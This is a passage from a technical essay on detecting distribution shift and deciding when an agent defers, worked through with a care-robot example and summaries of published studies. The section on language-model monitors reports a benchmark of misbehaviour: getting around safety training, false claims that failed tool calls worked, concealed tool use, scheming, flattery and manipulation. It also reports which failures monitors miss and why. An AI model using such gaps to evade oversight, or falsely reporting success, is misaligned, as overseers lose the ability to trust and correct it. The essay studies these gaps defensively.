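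Liu and colleagues found that some stored vectors lie far from the centre of the training data, close to the features of OOD inputs, so they propose moving each feature's extreme stored values in to a fixed limit. This would happen to help here, because the 10 stored empty beds would look occupied and a new empty bed would no longer have a match. However, rare but harmless mornings would also lose their matches.

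Neither kind of distance can detect a hidden absence, because the network computes its features from the image alone.

### When the features leave out the difference

Even a visible difference from the training data goes undetected if the network has no feature for it. Li and colleagues point out that training doesn't push a classifier to learn distinctions that don't help it separate its own classes. They trained one on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

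The care robot's network may be in the same position. If it was trained only to find the table and set down a cup, it could do both perfectly without any feature that represents the patient.

To estimate how much of the problem lies in the features, Li and colleagues trained an oracle, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples of both ordinary and OOD features. The oracle has OOD examples that a real detector lacks, so Li and colleagues treat its score on new images as an estimate of the best score any feature-based test could reach. It isn't a strict upper bound, because a nonlinear classifier might find differences that a linear one can't. They used networks trained on ImageNet, with OOD images from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000. Even for the largest network they compared, which had trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC was more than five points below a perfect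 score.

Ordinary detectors did much worse than the oracle because they also measured differences that didn't help distinguish OOD images from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues found the directions in feature space along which the combined set of ordinary and OOD images varied most. They then measured Mahalanobis distance along only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever number gave the best result. This raised the AUROC by over 10 points on average.

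A designer couldn't do this in practice without knowing what the OOD images would be, and directions that suit one kind of image don't suit another. The 32 directions that helped most with the unfamiliar ImageNet classes made the test significantly worse at detecting textures, as well as plants and animals from another collection. For the care robot, a few directions might separate empty beds from occupied ones regardless of wall colour, but someone has to decide that the patient is what matters before looking for those directions.

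### Uncertainty about the answer

A classifier's last layer gives each class k a score f_k(x), called a logit. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities:

p(k|x) = exp f_k(x) / Σⱼ exp fⱼ(x).

The simplest uncertainty test flags an input when the model's highest label probability is low. This measures how uncertain the model is about which of its labels applies, not whether any of them does.

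Li and colleagues give the example of a cat-dog classifier shown an airplane. The classifier must divide a total probability of 1 between cat and dog, whatever is in the picture. Suppose it tells cats from dogs by their pointed ears, and the airplane's tail fin activates the same features. If the logits are 6 for cat and 1 for dog, the probability of cat is 0.993, and the test accepts the airplane as a clear picture of a cat.

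Trained networks make errors like this. A small classifier that Li and colleagues trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks, with about the same confidence as it had for real trucks. They also found that when the threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary images, a test on the highest class probability let through 66.5% of OOD images on average, across 14 models and three OOD collections. In a language task, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, several uncertainty scores let through about 95% of the examples taken from image captions.

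Models can also be uncertain about ordinary inputs. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct, and the networks were much less confident about them. When Li and colleagues compared only these photographs with OOD images, the AUROC was about 0.6.

The energy score avoids one of these problems. It is

E(x) = −ln Σₖ exp f_k(x),

and a high value means that the total evidence for all the known labels is weak. Logits of 6 and 1 give the same probabilities as logits of 1 and −4, because only the difference between them affects the softmax. But the energy is about −6 in the first case and −1 in the second, so an energy test can flag the second input as unlike either class. It still accepts the airplane with logits of 6 and 1. In the results from Li and colleagues, its average error was also above 60%.

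An agent's uncertainty is usually about what to do. The robot would choose to deliver the cup rather than call a nurse even without looking, because delivery was right on nearly every training morning. If the patient's arm sometimes blocked the table, an empty bed might make the robot even more certain, because no arm would be in the way.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of networks that differ in something like their random starting values but learn the same task. Where their predictions differ, the training data has presumably left the answer open. A standard measure of this is

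disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is the entropy. If one network gives delivery a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their average is 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69 nats, but each prediction alone has an entropy of only 0.33. The disagreement is therefore about 0.37. If both networks give 0.5, it is zero, because they agree that the case is uncertain. This should separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar but ambiguous ones, which a test on the highest class probability can't do.

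Li and colleagues object that this kind of disagreement disappears as the training set grows, even though OOD inputs remain. They trained a single layer to classify airplanes, dogs and trucks from another network's features, and estimated the range of weights consistent with the data. As they added training images, that range shrank and OOD detection got worse, until it was about as poor as with a single set of weights.

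The objection is strongest when the data eventually determines the model, as it does for a single layer. But if the patient was present in every training episode, no amount of data determines what a delivery to an empty room is worth. An ensemble that covered all the remaining possibilities would go on disagreeing about it. Real ensembles may not cover them, because networks with the same design and training method have the same inductive bias and tend to fill the gap in the same way. If five robots all learned that a cup on the table counts as success, they would agree in the empty room. (Some researchers compare possible reward functions instead of predictions, so that the disagreement is about the goal.)

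### Where these scores do well

Li and colleagues concede that scores based on features or uncertainty sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report that distance tests work well on images from a clearly different domain, such as textures, and less well on images that resemble the training data but show new categories.

*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) compared several tests for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The OOD inputs were house numbers, objects from 50 unrelated categories, and random noise. The average AUROC was 0.883 for an ensemble of five networks and 0.897 for nearest neighbours. To reach these averages, both tests must have scored at least 0.64 on house numbers, even if they were perfect on the other two sets. Surprisal from the Glow model scored 0.083 on house numbers, so both tests improve on raw density in the case where density tests looked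 worst.

Ray's own method averaged 0.948, but its training data included 5,000 images of house numbers from the same collection as the test images. This makes the comparison less fair, since designers usually can't collect examples of unexpected inputs in advance.

Li and colleagues tested how well training on examples of unfamiliar inputs helps a classifier recognise other unfamiliar inputs. They trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus an "unseen" class of cups and skyscrapers. It then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another experiment, they trained a network to be uncertain about a broad set of outliers. It got better at detecting new categories on most test sets, but its accuracy on altered images of familiar categories fell by over 10%. A robot with that training might notice more strange objects but have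 more trouble finding the table in a green room.

### Comparing a forecast with what happens

Some agents have a world model, a network that predicts what they will observe after taking certain actions. Such an agent can compare each forecast with what actually happens. A simple measure of the error over the next n steps is

error(t) = (1/n) · Σ |forecast for step t+i − observation at step t+i|, for i = 1 to n.

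*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) tracks one prediction error for the agent's observations and another for its rewards. Both stay fairly flat once the world model has finished training, so a fixed threshold is enough to detect a change. The method assumes that the policy is unreliable wherever the world model is, because both learned from the same data.

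Prediction error can detect a change in dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions, even if every observation looks normal. If one of the care robot's wheels wears down, the robot still sees the usual corridor, but it drifts left whenever it tries to drive straight. A density test on single images would not detect this. A model that uses the robot's action to predict the next image would put the door handle in the wrong place, which would show up as prediction error.

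*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) demonstrates the effect in LunarLander, a game in which an agent must land a spacecraft gently between two markers. The agent sees only images of the scene, and its world model forecasts the next 16 steps. When the researchers pushed the spacecraft up and to the right, the forecast visibly diverged from the real images. Over the following steps the two gradually converged again, although the spacecraft was now in a different place. It eventually drifted so far right that the model predicted it would disappear.

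The temporary recovery shows a weakness of prediction error for an agent that stops only while the error is high. The error rises when something surprising happens, but it can fall again while the consequences remain. For the robot, the surprising event was the ambulance, which came when the robot wasn't there.

On the morning after, the room is also easy to predict. Nothing in it moves, whereas a patient who is awake turns over and reaches for things. If forecast errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the surprisal of an observation is

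(observation − forecast)²/(2σ²) + a constant,

so this is still a low-probability test, now applied to what happens next. Like the earlier one, it adds up everything in the picture and can give a lower score to an empty room than to an occupied one.

The robot could improve its chances by waiting. If the patient takes her tablets within ten minutes on 95% of mornings, a cup that is still full after ten minutes has a surprisal of 3 nats, compared with 0.05 for an empty cup. Someone would still have to restrict the test to the cup, because 3 nats is far too little to stand out in a whole image. Reward prediction error would help only if the reward depended on the patient taking the tablets. If the robot is rewarded for logging a delivery, it gets exactly the reward it predicted, so the error is zero even when the cup stays full.

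Prediction error helps with some hidden absences. Suppose a patient has left her bed, but a faulty camera keeps sending the robot an old picture of her in it. Each image looks ordinary, but the robot predicts that the view will change when it moves, and the view stays the same. The error doesn't reveal that she is gone, but it gives the robot a reason to stop trusting its camera.

### Possible actions and common actions

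An agent can measure prediction error only after it acts, which is too late when it has to choose between actions it hasn't yet tried. Jing and Boularias (2025), in *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection*, note that many visual world models need training data that covers nearly all states and actions, or their forecasts diverge from reality. They therefore use a type of autoencoder as a novelty detector to steer the planner away from plans whose forecasts fall outside the training data.

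How strict should such a restriction be? Researchers have studied this question closely in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and can't try anything out. Let β(a|s) be the behaviour policy, the probability that whoever made the recordings took action a in state s. Many of these methods learn a function Q(s, a) that estimates the total future reward, by moving it towards

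r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for less. The maximum is the source of the trouble. If Q overestimates an action that never appears in the recordings, the maximum tends to select that action, and no new experience corrects the mistake. The error then spreads to earlier states.

Kumar, Tucker and colleagues showed this in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) by training a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. The agent's real returns were negative, but its estimated values were large and positive. More recordings of the same kind didn't fix the problem.

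One remedy is a density constraint, which keeps the agent's policy π close to β, so that actions which were common in the recordings stay common. Kumar and colleagues argued that this is too strict. Their alternative is a support constraint:

π(a|s) = 0 wherever β(a|s) < ε.

An action only has to be possible under the data, not common. Suppose the care robot's recordings come from a robot that chose at random between ten corridors, one of them much faster than the rest. With ε = 0.05, the support constraint lets the new robot take the fast corridor every time. A density constraint could limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far π departs from β, to 0.1 nats. The robot could then take the fast corridor on only about 26% of trips, although the recordings contain plenty of evidence that it is the best one.

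In Kumar and colleagues' theory, the threshold ε controls a trade-off. Allowing more policies makes it more likely that a good one is among them, but also lets the agent rely on value estimates for states and actions that the data covers poorly.

A support constraint with ε above zero still tests for low density, but it doesn't rank the actions that pass. Armstrong's penalty for improbable situations, by contrast, increases with every fall in probability, even between two situations that training covered well. *Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a penalty of fixed strength outside the support and none inside it.

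Later work cast doubt on whether Kumar and colleagues' algorithm had succeeded because of its support constraint. The algorithm enforced the constraint indirectly, by limiting a statistical distance between small samples of actions from the two policies. Wu, Tucker and Nachum rebuilt it in *Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019) and found that training almost never satisfied this limit at the recommended setting, so the algorithm in effect applied a large penalty for departing from the data. A simpler version with a fixed penalty did slightly better. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) summarizes this work as showing that the choice of distance mattered far less than an extensive search for good settings.

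The choice can matter when the recordings mix different behaviours. *BRAC+* (2021) reports that the sample-based distance gave OOD actions a low penalty on data combining a mediocre and an expert policy. In two such tasks, agents that used this distance did no better than copying the recordings, while agents that used the Kullback–Leibler divergence did far better.

*Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimates β directly with a density model of the recorded actions. Enforcing a minimum density in every state would require a huge or even infinite number of constraints, so the method constrains the average density instead. This could still allow improbable actions in a few states.

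Other methods don't need to constrain the density of each action. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) describes a 2023 method by Xiao and colleagues that learns only from recorded actions. It weights each action by exp(A/α)/β(a|s), where A is how much better the action is than the policy's average, α controls how strongly the policy favours better actions, and β(a|s) is how often the action occurs in state s in the recordings. Dividing by β cancels out this frequency, so an action's total weight depends on how good it is.

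In *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025) use distance instead. Their agent may consider any action within a certain radius of a recorded one. The radius is smaller around good actions, where there is less to gain from searching. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks.

Mao and colleagues also prove a ceiling on what a density constraint allows:

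return of π ≤ return of β + 2R√ε/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible reward per step and ε now limits the distance between the policies. The ceiling is often too high to matter. With γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100R in total, so the formula rules out nothing unless ε is below 0.000025. The corridor example is a better argument for support constraints than this theorem.

None of these constraints would stop the robot on the morning after the ambulance came. The recordings contain hundreds of deliveries with nearly the same image, so delivering the cup is both possible and common.

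### Monitors for language models

*Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these measures on conversations with AI assistants. Developers often use a guard model, a language model trained to estimate the probability that a conversation is unsafe. Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of failure that it is hard to find a kind they haven't seen. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own on 85,164 conversations, leaving out certain known failures.

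Their benchmark, MOOD, has seven test sets of those omitted failures: attempts to get around safety training, false claims about tools, concealed use of tools, insecure code, scheming, extreme flattery and attempts to control the user. The false claims closely resemble the care robot's problem. In training, tool calls always succeeded and were labelled "safe". In the test, a call fails and the assistant tells the user it worked.

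Feng and colleagues combined the guard model's score with a score for unfamiliarity:

combined score = guard score + λ · OOD score.

They chose the largest weight λ that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations. The OOD scores included the Mahalanobis distance of the guard model's internal activations and perplexity, which rises with the average surprisal of the words. They also tried an ensemble of five guard models and used the highest of the five scores.

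The table gives the percentage of failures that each monitor caught with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary safe conversations. The average is over all seven sets. The last column gives the percentage of harmless conversations, machine-translated into Swahili, that the monitor wrongly flagged. All the monitors use Gemma 2 9B, a mid-sized open model.

| Monitor | Average | Getting around safety training | False claims about tools | Concealed tool use | Insecure code | Swahili false alarms |
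|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 38.8 | 46.3 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Five guard models | 37.1 | 48.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1 | 61.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.9 |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 44.8 | 64.7 | 2.7 | 8.5 | 1.8 | 98.4 |
| Guard + both | 45.7 | 70.0 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 97.8 |

Adding both OOD scores raised the average by about 7 points. For another family of models, a 1.5-billion-parameter guard with both scores caught 36.7% of failures, slightly more than a 32-billion-parameter guard without either. The ensemble didn't help, because its members' outputs were highly correlated.

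But every monitor in the table missed over 90% of the failures involving tools or insecure code. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity works when many words are unusual, as in extreme flattery, and fails when only a few are. If 5 words in a 500-word conversation each have 6 nats more surprisal than usual, the average rises by only 0.06 nats. The patient's absence is hard to detect from an image's total surprisal for much the same reason. Activations have a different weakness. Feng and colleagues suspect that a model's internal representations can merge cases whose differences didn't matter in training, as happened with the cats and dogs.

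More varied training data helped with only some failures. Training the guard model on six of the test sets as well as the original data made it much better at detecting concealed tool use and scheming in the set left out. For most of the other failures, it did about as well as the combined detections of guards each trained on one additional set.

The Swahili conversations are like the green walls, since the translation changes nearly every word but makes nothing unsafe. With the Mahalanobis score, the monitor flagged 98.4% of them. Adding 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to calculate the distance reduced this to 7.6%, and the average detection rate stayed at 44.8%. Staff at the care home could do the same for the paint by adding a few photographs of the green room. They would have to check each one carefully, because if they approved a photograph of the heaped blanket without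 looking under the blanket, they would teach the detector to accept an empty bed.

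## Should shift be measured by its effect on the task?

The effect on the task is the right measure for deciding when an agent should stop. This measure ranks the empty bed above the green walls, which most of the tests so far failed to do. But an agent can't observe the effect before it acts, so someone has to estimate how likely the action is to fail. These estimates are least reliable in unfamiliar conditions, where the agent most needs them.

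### Shift as a change in expected loss

Let P be the training distribution, Q the distribution in use, and ℓ the agent's loss in an episode. The effect of the shift is

E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ],

which is the average loss in use minus the average loss in training. Suppose a missed dose costs 100 and the care robot's patient missed one dose in a thousand during training, for an average loss of 0.1. If she misses one in a hundred after the repainting, the average loss is 1, so the shift has a size of 0.9. If deliveries fail on 90% of the mornings when she is away, a run of such mornings is a shift of 89.9.

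Designers who don't know the loss exactly may still know that it belongs to some class G of functions. They can then bound the effect:

|E_Q[ℓ] − E_P[ℓ]| ≤ the largest |E_Q[g] − E_P[g]| for any g in G.

The bound is only useful if the class G is small. Suppose G contains every function of the image with values between 0 and 100. One of them is 100 for images with green walls and 0 for all others, so its average rises from 0 to 100 when the staff repaint the room green. The bound is therefore 100, although the loss rose by only 0.9. Removing the functions that depend on wall colour would lower the bound, but the designers would have to know that wall colour doesn't matter.

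The bound also fails for hidden absences if G contains only functions of the image. The averages of these functions don't change, so the bound is zero no matter how many doses the patient misses.

### When to stop for a single input

An average over many mornings doesn't settle what the robot should do on this one. For a single input x, let p(x) be the probability that the agent's action fails, L the loss if it does, and c the cost of deferring, which means handing the decision to someone else. The agent should defer when

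p(x) · L > c.

Suppose the penalty for calling a nurse is 5. The green walls add 400 nats of surprisal and give the delivery a 1% chance of failing, because the robot might misjudge where the table is. The empty bed adds 6.9 nats, as calculated earlier, and delivery fails 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the patient is only in the bathroom. The low-probability test from that calculation flags an otherwise average image if something adds more than 82 nats.

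| | Added surprisal | Chance of failure | Expected loss from delivering | Low-probability test | Deferral rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green walls | 400 nats | 1% | 1 | stop | deliver |
| Empty bed | 6.9 nats | 90% | 90 | deliver | call a nurse |

Under this rule, the robot should call a nurse when the chance of failure exceeds c/L, here 5%. If the loss from a missed dose were 1,000, the threshold would be 0.5%, and the robot should call a nurse about the green walls too. If the loss were 4, calling a nurse would never be worthwhile, even for an empty bed. So whether an agent should stop on an input depends on the task and the available help as well as on the training data.

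*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) credits a 1970 paper by Chow with founding the study of classifiers that may reject an input instead of classifying it.

### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

A monitor is a component that tries to reject a network's unsafe predictions before they do harm. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs it gets right:

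scope of f = {x : f(x) = the correct answer for x}.

Any other input is out of model scope, wherever it comes from. Two networks with the same training data can have different scopes, so an input can be out of scope for one but not the other.

Measuring shift by its effect on the task avoids having to decide where a distribution ends. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photographs in three steps, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It isn't obvious which step takes the photographs out of distribution. If the first step does, a perfect OOD detector would reject all the photographs brightened at that step, although the network labels four in five of them correctly.

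The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers as ordinary data. For each, Guérin and colleagues prepared nine OOD sets: three with unfamiliar classes, three with altered brightness, blur or coarser pixels, and three with images altered to fool the network. They tested two networks per ordinary dataset, for a total of 54 test cases. They first simulated a perfect OOD detector, using the known source of each image. Even with unfamiliar classes, where the network can't be right, this detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. It missed more on the other kinds of OOD data.

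The missed errors are mistakes on ordinary images, so their share of all errors depends on the mix of ordinary and unfamiliar images in the test. Suppose a network gets 93.7% of ordinary images right, and a test contains 10,000 ordinary images and 10,000 of unfamiliar objects. The perfect detector misses 630 of 10,630 errors, or 6%. If the test contains only 100 images of unfamiliar objects, the detector misses 630 of 730 errors, or 86%. An agent that rarely meets anything unfamiliar may make most of its mistakes in ordinary conditions.

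Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors, including Mahalanobis distance, the highest class probability and the energy score. Another of the six, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training features and rejects any input whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors, but it was not the most cautious monitor when they scored all six on OOD detection. A designer who wanted to miss as few errors as possible and relied on the OOD scores would have picked the wrong monitor.

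They also improved Outside-the-Box by leaving out training images the network had misclassified. One network misclassified only 127 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, but such images are often outliers that stretch the boxes. Across the 54 cases, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The same idea could help the care robot's nearest-neighbour test, which accepted a new empty bed because ten stored images also showed one. If the designers knew that those ten deliveries had failed, they could delete the images, and a new empty bed would no longer have a close match.

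### Testing whether a shift does harm

Designers can also watch the average loss of a deployed system. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call a shift harmful if it raises the expected loss by more than a tolerance ε, and benign otherwise. Their test works as follows:

1. From labelled training-like cases, compute an upper confidence bound U on the expected loss in training.
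2. After each new case in use, compute a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average loss so far.
3. Raise an alarm if Lₜ > U + ε.

For the second step, Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences, which are bounds that hold simultaneously at all times. If the shift is benign, the probability that the test ever raises an alarm stays below a chosen limit, however long it runs. Ordinary confidence bounds don't guarantee this, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. For example, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on 20 separate samples, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Their method requires the loss to be bounded and the cases to be independent, but it doesn't restrict the form of the shift.

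Averaging over the whole period can make the test slow. Suppose the robot makes 200 successful deliveries before the ambulance comes, and the tolerance is five percentage points above the training failure rate of 0.1%. The patient has to miss 11 doses before the average failure rate passes 5.1%, and the confidence bound takes longer to pass it. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe one remedy, which is to start a new test at every step and stop at the first alarm from any of them. This no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, so designers look at the average time between false alarms instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay of its own scheme is inversely related to the increase in loss, so more harmful shifts take less time to detect. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful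 Distribution Shifts* (2026) also compares the average loss in use with the training loss, and its method is designed to detect harmful shifts quickly with few false alarms.

Measuring loss requires labels (the correct answers or actual outcomes), and *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) notes that these usually aren't available when a detector has to decide. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) replace the labels with a second model that estimates the first model's error from the input. They use labelled data to find a threshold such that most cases with estimates above it have high error. Once the detector is in use, they raise an alarm when the share of inputs with estimates above the threshold becomes too large.

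The second model can be inaccurate as long as it mostly gives higher scores to worse errors. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and demand for rental bikes. They removed part of the training data so that the main model would do badly on some group, then gradually brought that group back. The second model's error estimates were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the true errors. Still, the thresholds caught between 40% and 90% of high-error cases, and usually no more than a quarter of the flagged cases were false alarms.

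The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of inputs with high estimated error but low true error doesn't grow in use. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of this assumption in realistic settings. But even when it holds, the test can miss a harmful shift. A hidden absence doesn't change the estimated errors, so the test raises no alarm even though the patient misses every dose.

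### Dissimilarity and regret

A situation can be very different from training without making the agent do worse. Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, therefore measure two quantities. Dissimilarity is how far a situation is from past experience, and regret is

loss from the agent's action − loss from the best action.

Boult and colleagues used CartPole, a simulation in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The agent observes the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rotation speed, but not gravity or other forces. They took a near-optimal agent that planned with a fixed model of the physics, then changed the physics and measured dissimilarity by how far the agent's forecasts were from what happened.

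Changing the strength of the agent's pushes made the forecasts worse, but over a wide range the agent kept the pole up just as well. Reasonable changes to gravity didn't hurt its performance either. A constant sideways force made both the forecasts and the performance worse. The difference is that a sideways force changes which way the agent should push, while under different gravity a pole that leans right presumably still needs a push to the right. An alarm based on prediction error alone wouldn't distinguish the change in push strength from the sideways force.

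Loss can also be high when regret is zero. If the sideways force is stronger than the agent's push, the pole falls whatever the agent does, so no action would have been better. An agent that can call for help should therefore count the call as one of its actions. Its regret is then its loss minus the loss from calling, which gives it a reason to defer when the task is impossible.

Boult and colleagues would call the green walls "managed novelty", which has almost no effect on regret. A hidden absence is "imperceptible novelty", a change in the world that doesn't show in the observations. It is also "nuisance novelty", because regret calculated from the observations disagrees with regret calculated from the true state. The robot saw a heaped blanket, which made delivering the best choice, so its regret based on the observations is zero. But the patient was in hospital, so the robot lost 100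 when it would have lost only 5 by calling, and its regret based on the true state is 95. Boult and colleagues advise researchers to avoid such cases in evaluations, or at least to account for them. This is reasonable when comparing agents, since no agent could have known better, but the care home has to count those mornings.

An agent can't use regret to decide when to stop, because it can only estimate regret afterwards. Only an observer with access to the true state can calculate regret exactly. Boult and colleagues also warn against fixing in advance what matters to a task, because new situations can affect the task in unpredictable ways.

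### Where does the failure probability come from?

The main objection to the deferral rule is that it assumes the figures of 1% and 90% are known. The robot would have to estimate them, which is the difficult part, and its estimates come from the same training as its behaviour. If its reward counted cups on the table, it would predict that a delivery to an empty room would succeed. The expected loss would then be zero, and it would never call a nurse. The CoinRun agents had the same problem, since removing the coin did not discernibly change the reward their critic predicted.

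More training of the same kind doesn't help, as with the patient who was present in every training episode. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut makes the same point about a coffee-making robot that sees a vase for the first time, and concludes that an agent should recognise such situations and ask for help.

Plaut and colleagues tried this in CoinRun, with the coin in random places. When an agent asked for help, a mentor that knew the goal took over for the rest of the level. They measured the average reward at different rates of asking. Asking when the agent's highest action probability was low did better than asking at random. An ensemble did not, nor did a method that encloses the training data in a sphere. The other successful method was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so that agents that had played longer were more likely to have asked. They point out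 that this works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. In the care home, the robot would usually have delivered the tablets before it asked.

A score can help predict failure without being a usable probability. Suppose a model reports a 10% chance of failure whenever it is right and 20% whenever it is wrong. The scores separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but an agent that defers whenever the score is above 5% would always defer. Plaut and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in language models answering multiple-choice questions. Models tuned for chat gave poorly calibrated probabilities, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence, say, were not right 80% of the time. Their confidence still helped to predict which answers were correct.

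Designers can correct for this by choosing the threshold from labelled examples, but the right threshold depends on what goes wrong. Dang and colleagues tested 24 monitors against nine kinds of OOD data each. Thresholds worked best when the designer tuned them on ordinary data plus examples of the same kind of OOD data. Without such examples, performance fell, and adding a broad collection of other kinds of OOD data didn't make up for it. When the threat was unknown, tuning on ordinary data alone generally worked better.

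An agent with broader knowledge than its task training may do better. A model that has read about hospitals might well know that tablets are useless in an empty room, even if no delivery in its training failed for that reason, though it would still need to notice that the room was empty. Plaut and colleagues gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks involving tools and told them to quit if they couldn't rule out negative consequences. On a scale from 0 to 3, the average safety score rose by 0.40 and the average helpfulness score fell by 0.03. Another language model assigned the scores, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the option to quit from the effect of a reminder about safety.

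### What outside information adds

Information from outside the agent can avoid this circularity. If a nurse records at noon whether the patient took her tablets, the designers learn the true loss, and a harmful-shift test can use it. The record arrives too late for that morning's dose but may help prevent the patient from missing the next one. It has to track whether she took the tablets, because a record of cups on the table would show no failures even if she hadn't taken them.

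The nurse can check only some of the deliveries, but she should choose them at random. If she checks one in ten, her records give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate, and she will on average discover a hidden absence at the tenth useless delivery. If she checks only when the robot asks, she may never discover it, because the robot has no reason to ask. And when the robot defers and the nurse takes over, nobody learns whether its delivery would have worked.

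Plaut describes a theoretical model, developed with Liaw, in which an agent must learn when to act under this limitation. The agent first acts in situations close to its training, then gradually in less familiar ones, and abstains where a mistake could do too much harm. Without any help, its average shortfall from the best possible policy goes to zero over time. The proof assumes that situations arrive independently and that the value of acting changes only gradually with distance from training. The second assumption doesn't hold in the care home, where two mornings can look identical on camera even though a delivery succeeds on only one.

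Delayed outcomes don't protect against irreversible mistakes, because the first label may arrive after the damage is done. To prevent these mistakes, the agent needs a check before it acts, such as a pressure sensor in the bed or the hospital's list of admissions. These checks supply evidence that the image lacks, but only on questions the designers anticipated.

A check that adds only a small loss can be worthwhile even when deferral isn't. Suppose the patient doesn't answer the robot's greeting, so the probability that she is away rises to 2%. Delivering then has an expected loss of about 2, less than the loss of 5 from calling a nurse. If lifting the blanket adds a loss of 0.5 and the robot calls a nurse only when the bed is empty, the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.6, so the robot should check.

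### Why notice a harmless change?

A harmless change may be evidence of a harmful one. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) gives two reasons for detecting a shift: it affects a classifier's performance, and it often reflects a change in how the data are produced. If the care home usually repaints a room after a patient moves out, green walls are good evidence that the patient has gone, even though the paint itself doesn't affect the value of a delivery.

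Unfamiliarity is also a reason to doubt the estimated chance of failure. The monitors that estimate it can themselves break down on unfamiliar inputs, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* with noisy images of runways. Suppose the designers think there is a 10% chance that the robot's vision works badly against green walls, in which case half its deliveries would fail. Otherwise the chance of failure is 1%, as before. The overall chance is

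0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059,

so the expected loss is 5.9 and the robot should call a nurse after all. If the nurse watches one delivery and it succeeds, the probability of bad vision falls to about 5%. The expected loss of the next delivery is then 3.6, and the robot can go back to working alone.

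## Can disagreement between possible goals reveal a lost variable?

Disagreement between possible goals can reveal a lost variable, but only if at least one of the goals depends on it. The agent keeps several goals that all fit the training data, and becomes careful when they favour different actions. This helps with a case that the deferral rule can't handle, because the rule requires a probability of failure, and it isn't clear what counts as failure once the patient has an implant instead of tablets.

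### Translating a goal into a new model

An agent uses a model of the world, or ontology, to predict and evaluate the results of its actions, and its utility function may refer to things in that model. If the agent adopts a better model, its goal may no longer be well defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. In the paper's example, an agent that knows classical physics has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it works out from the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new model may not mention them at all.

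One way to avoid the problem is to define utility by the agent's inputs, which stay the same whatever model it uses. AIXI, a theoretical agent proposed by Marcus Hutter, does this by trying to maximise the values in its reward channel. But as de Blanc objects, designers care about changes in the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those changes that the agent may manipulate.

His alternative is to translate the utility function. Let U give the utility of each state in the old model, and let φ map each state s of the new model to a state of the old one. The utility of s is then U(φ(s)). If s could correspond to several old states, φ gives each a probability and the agent averages their utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

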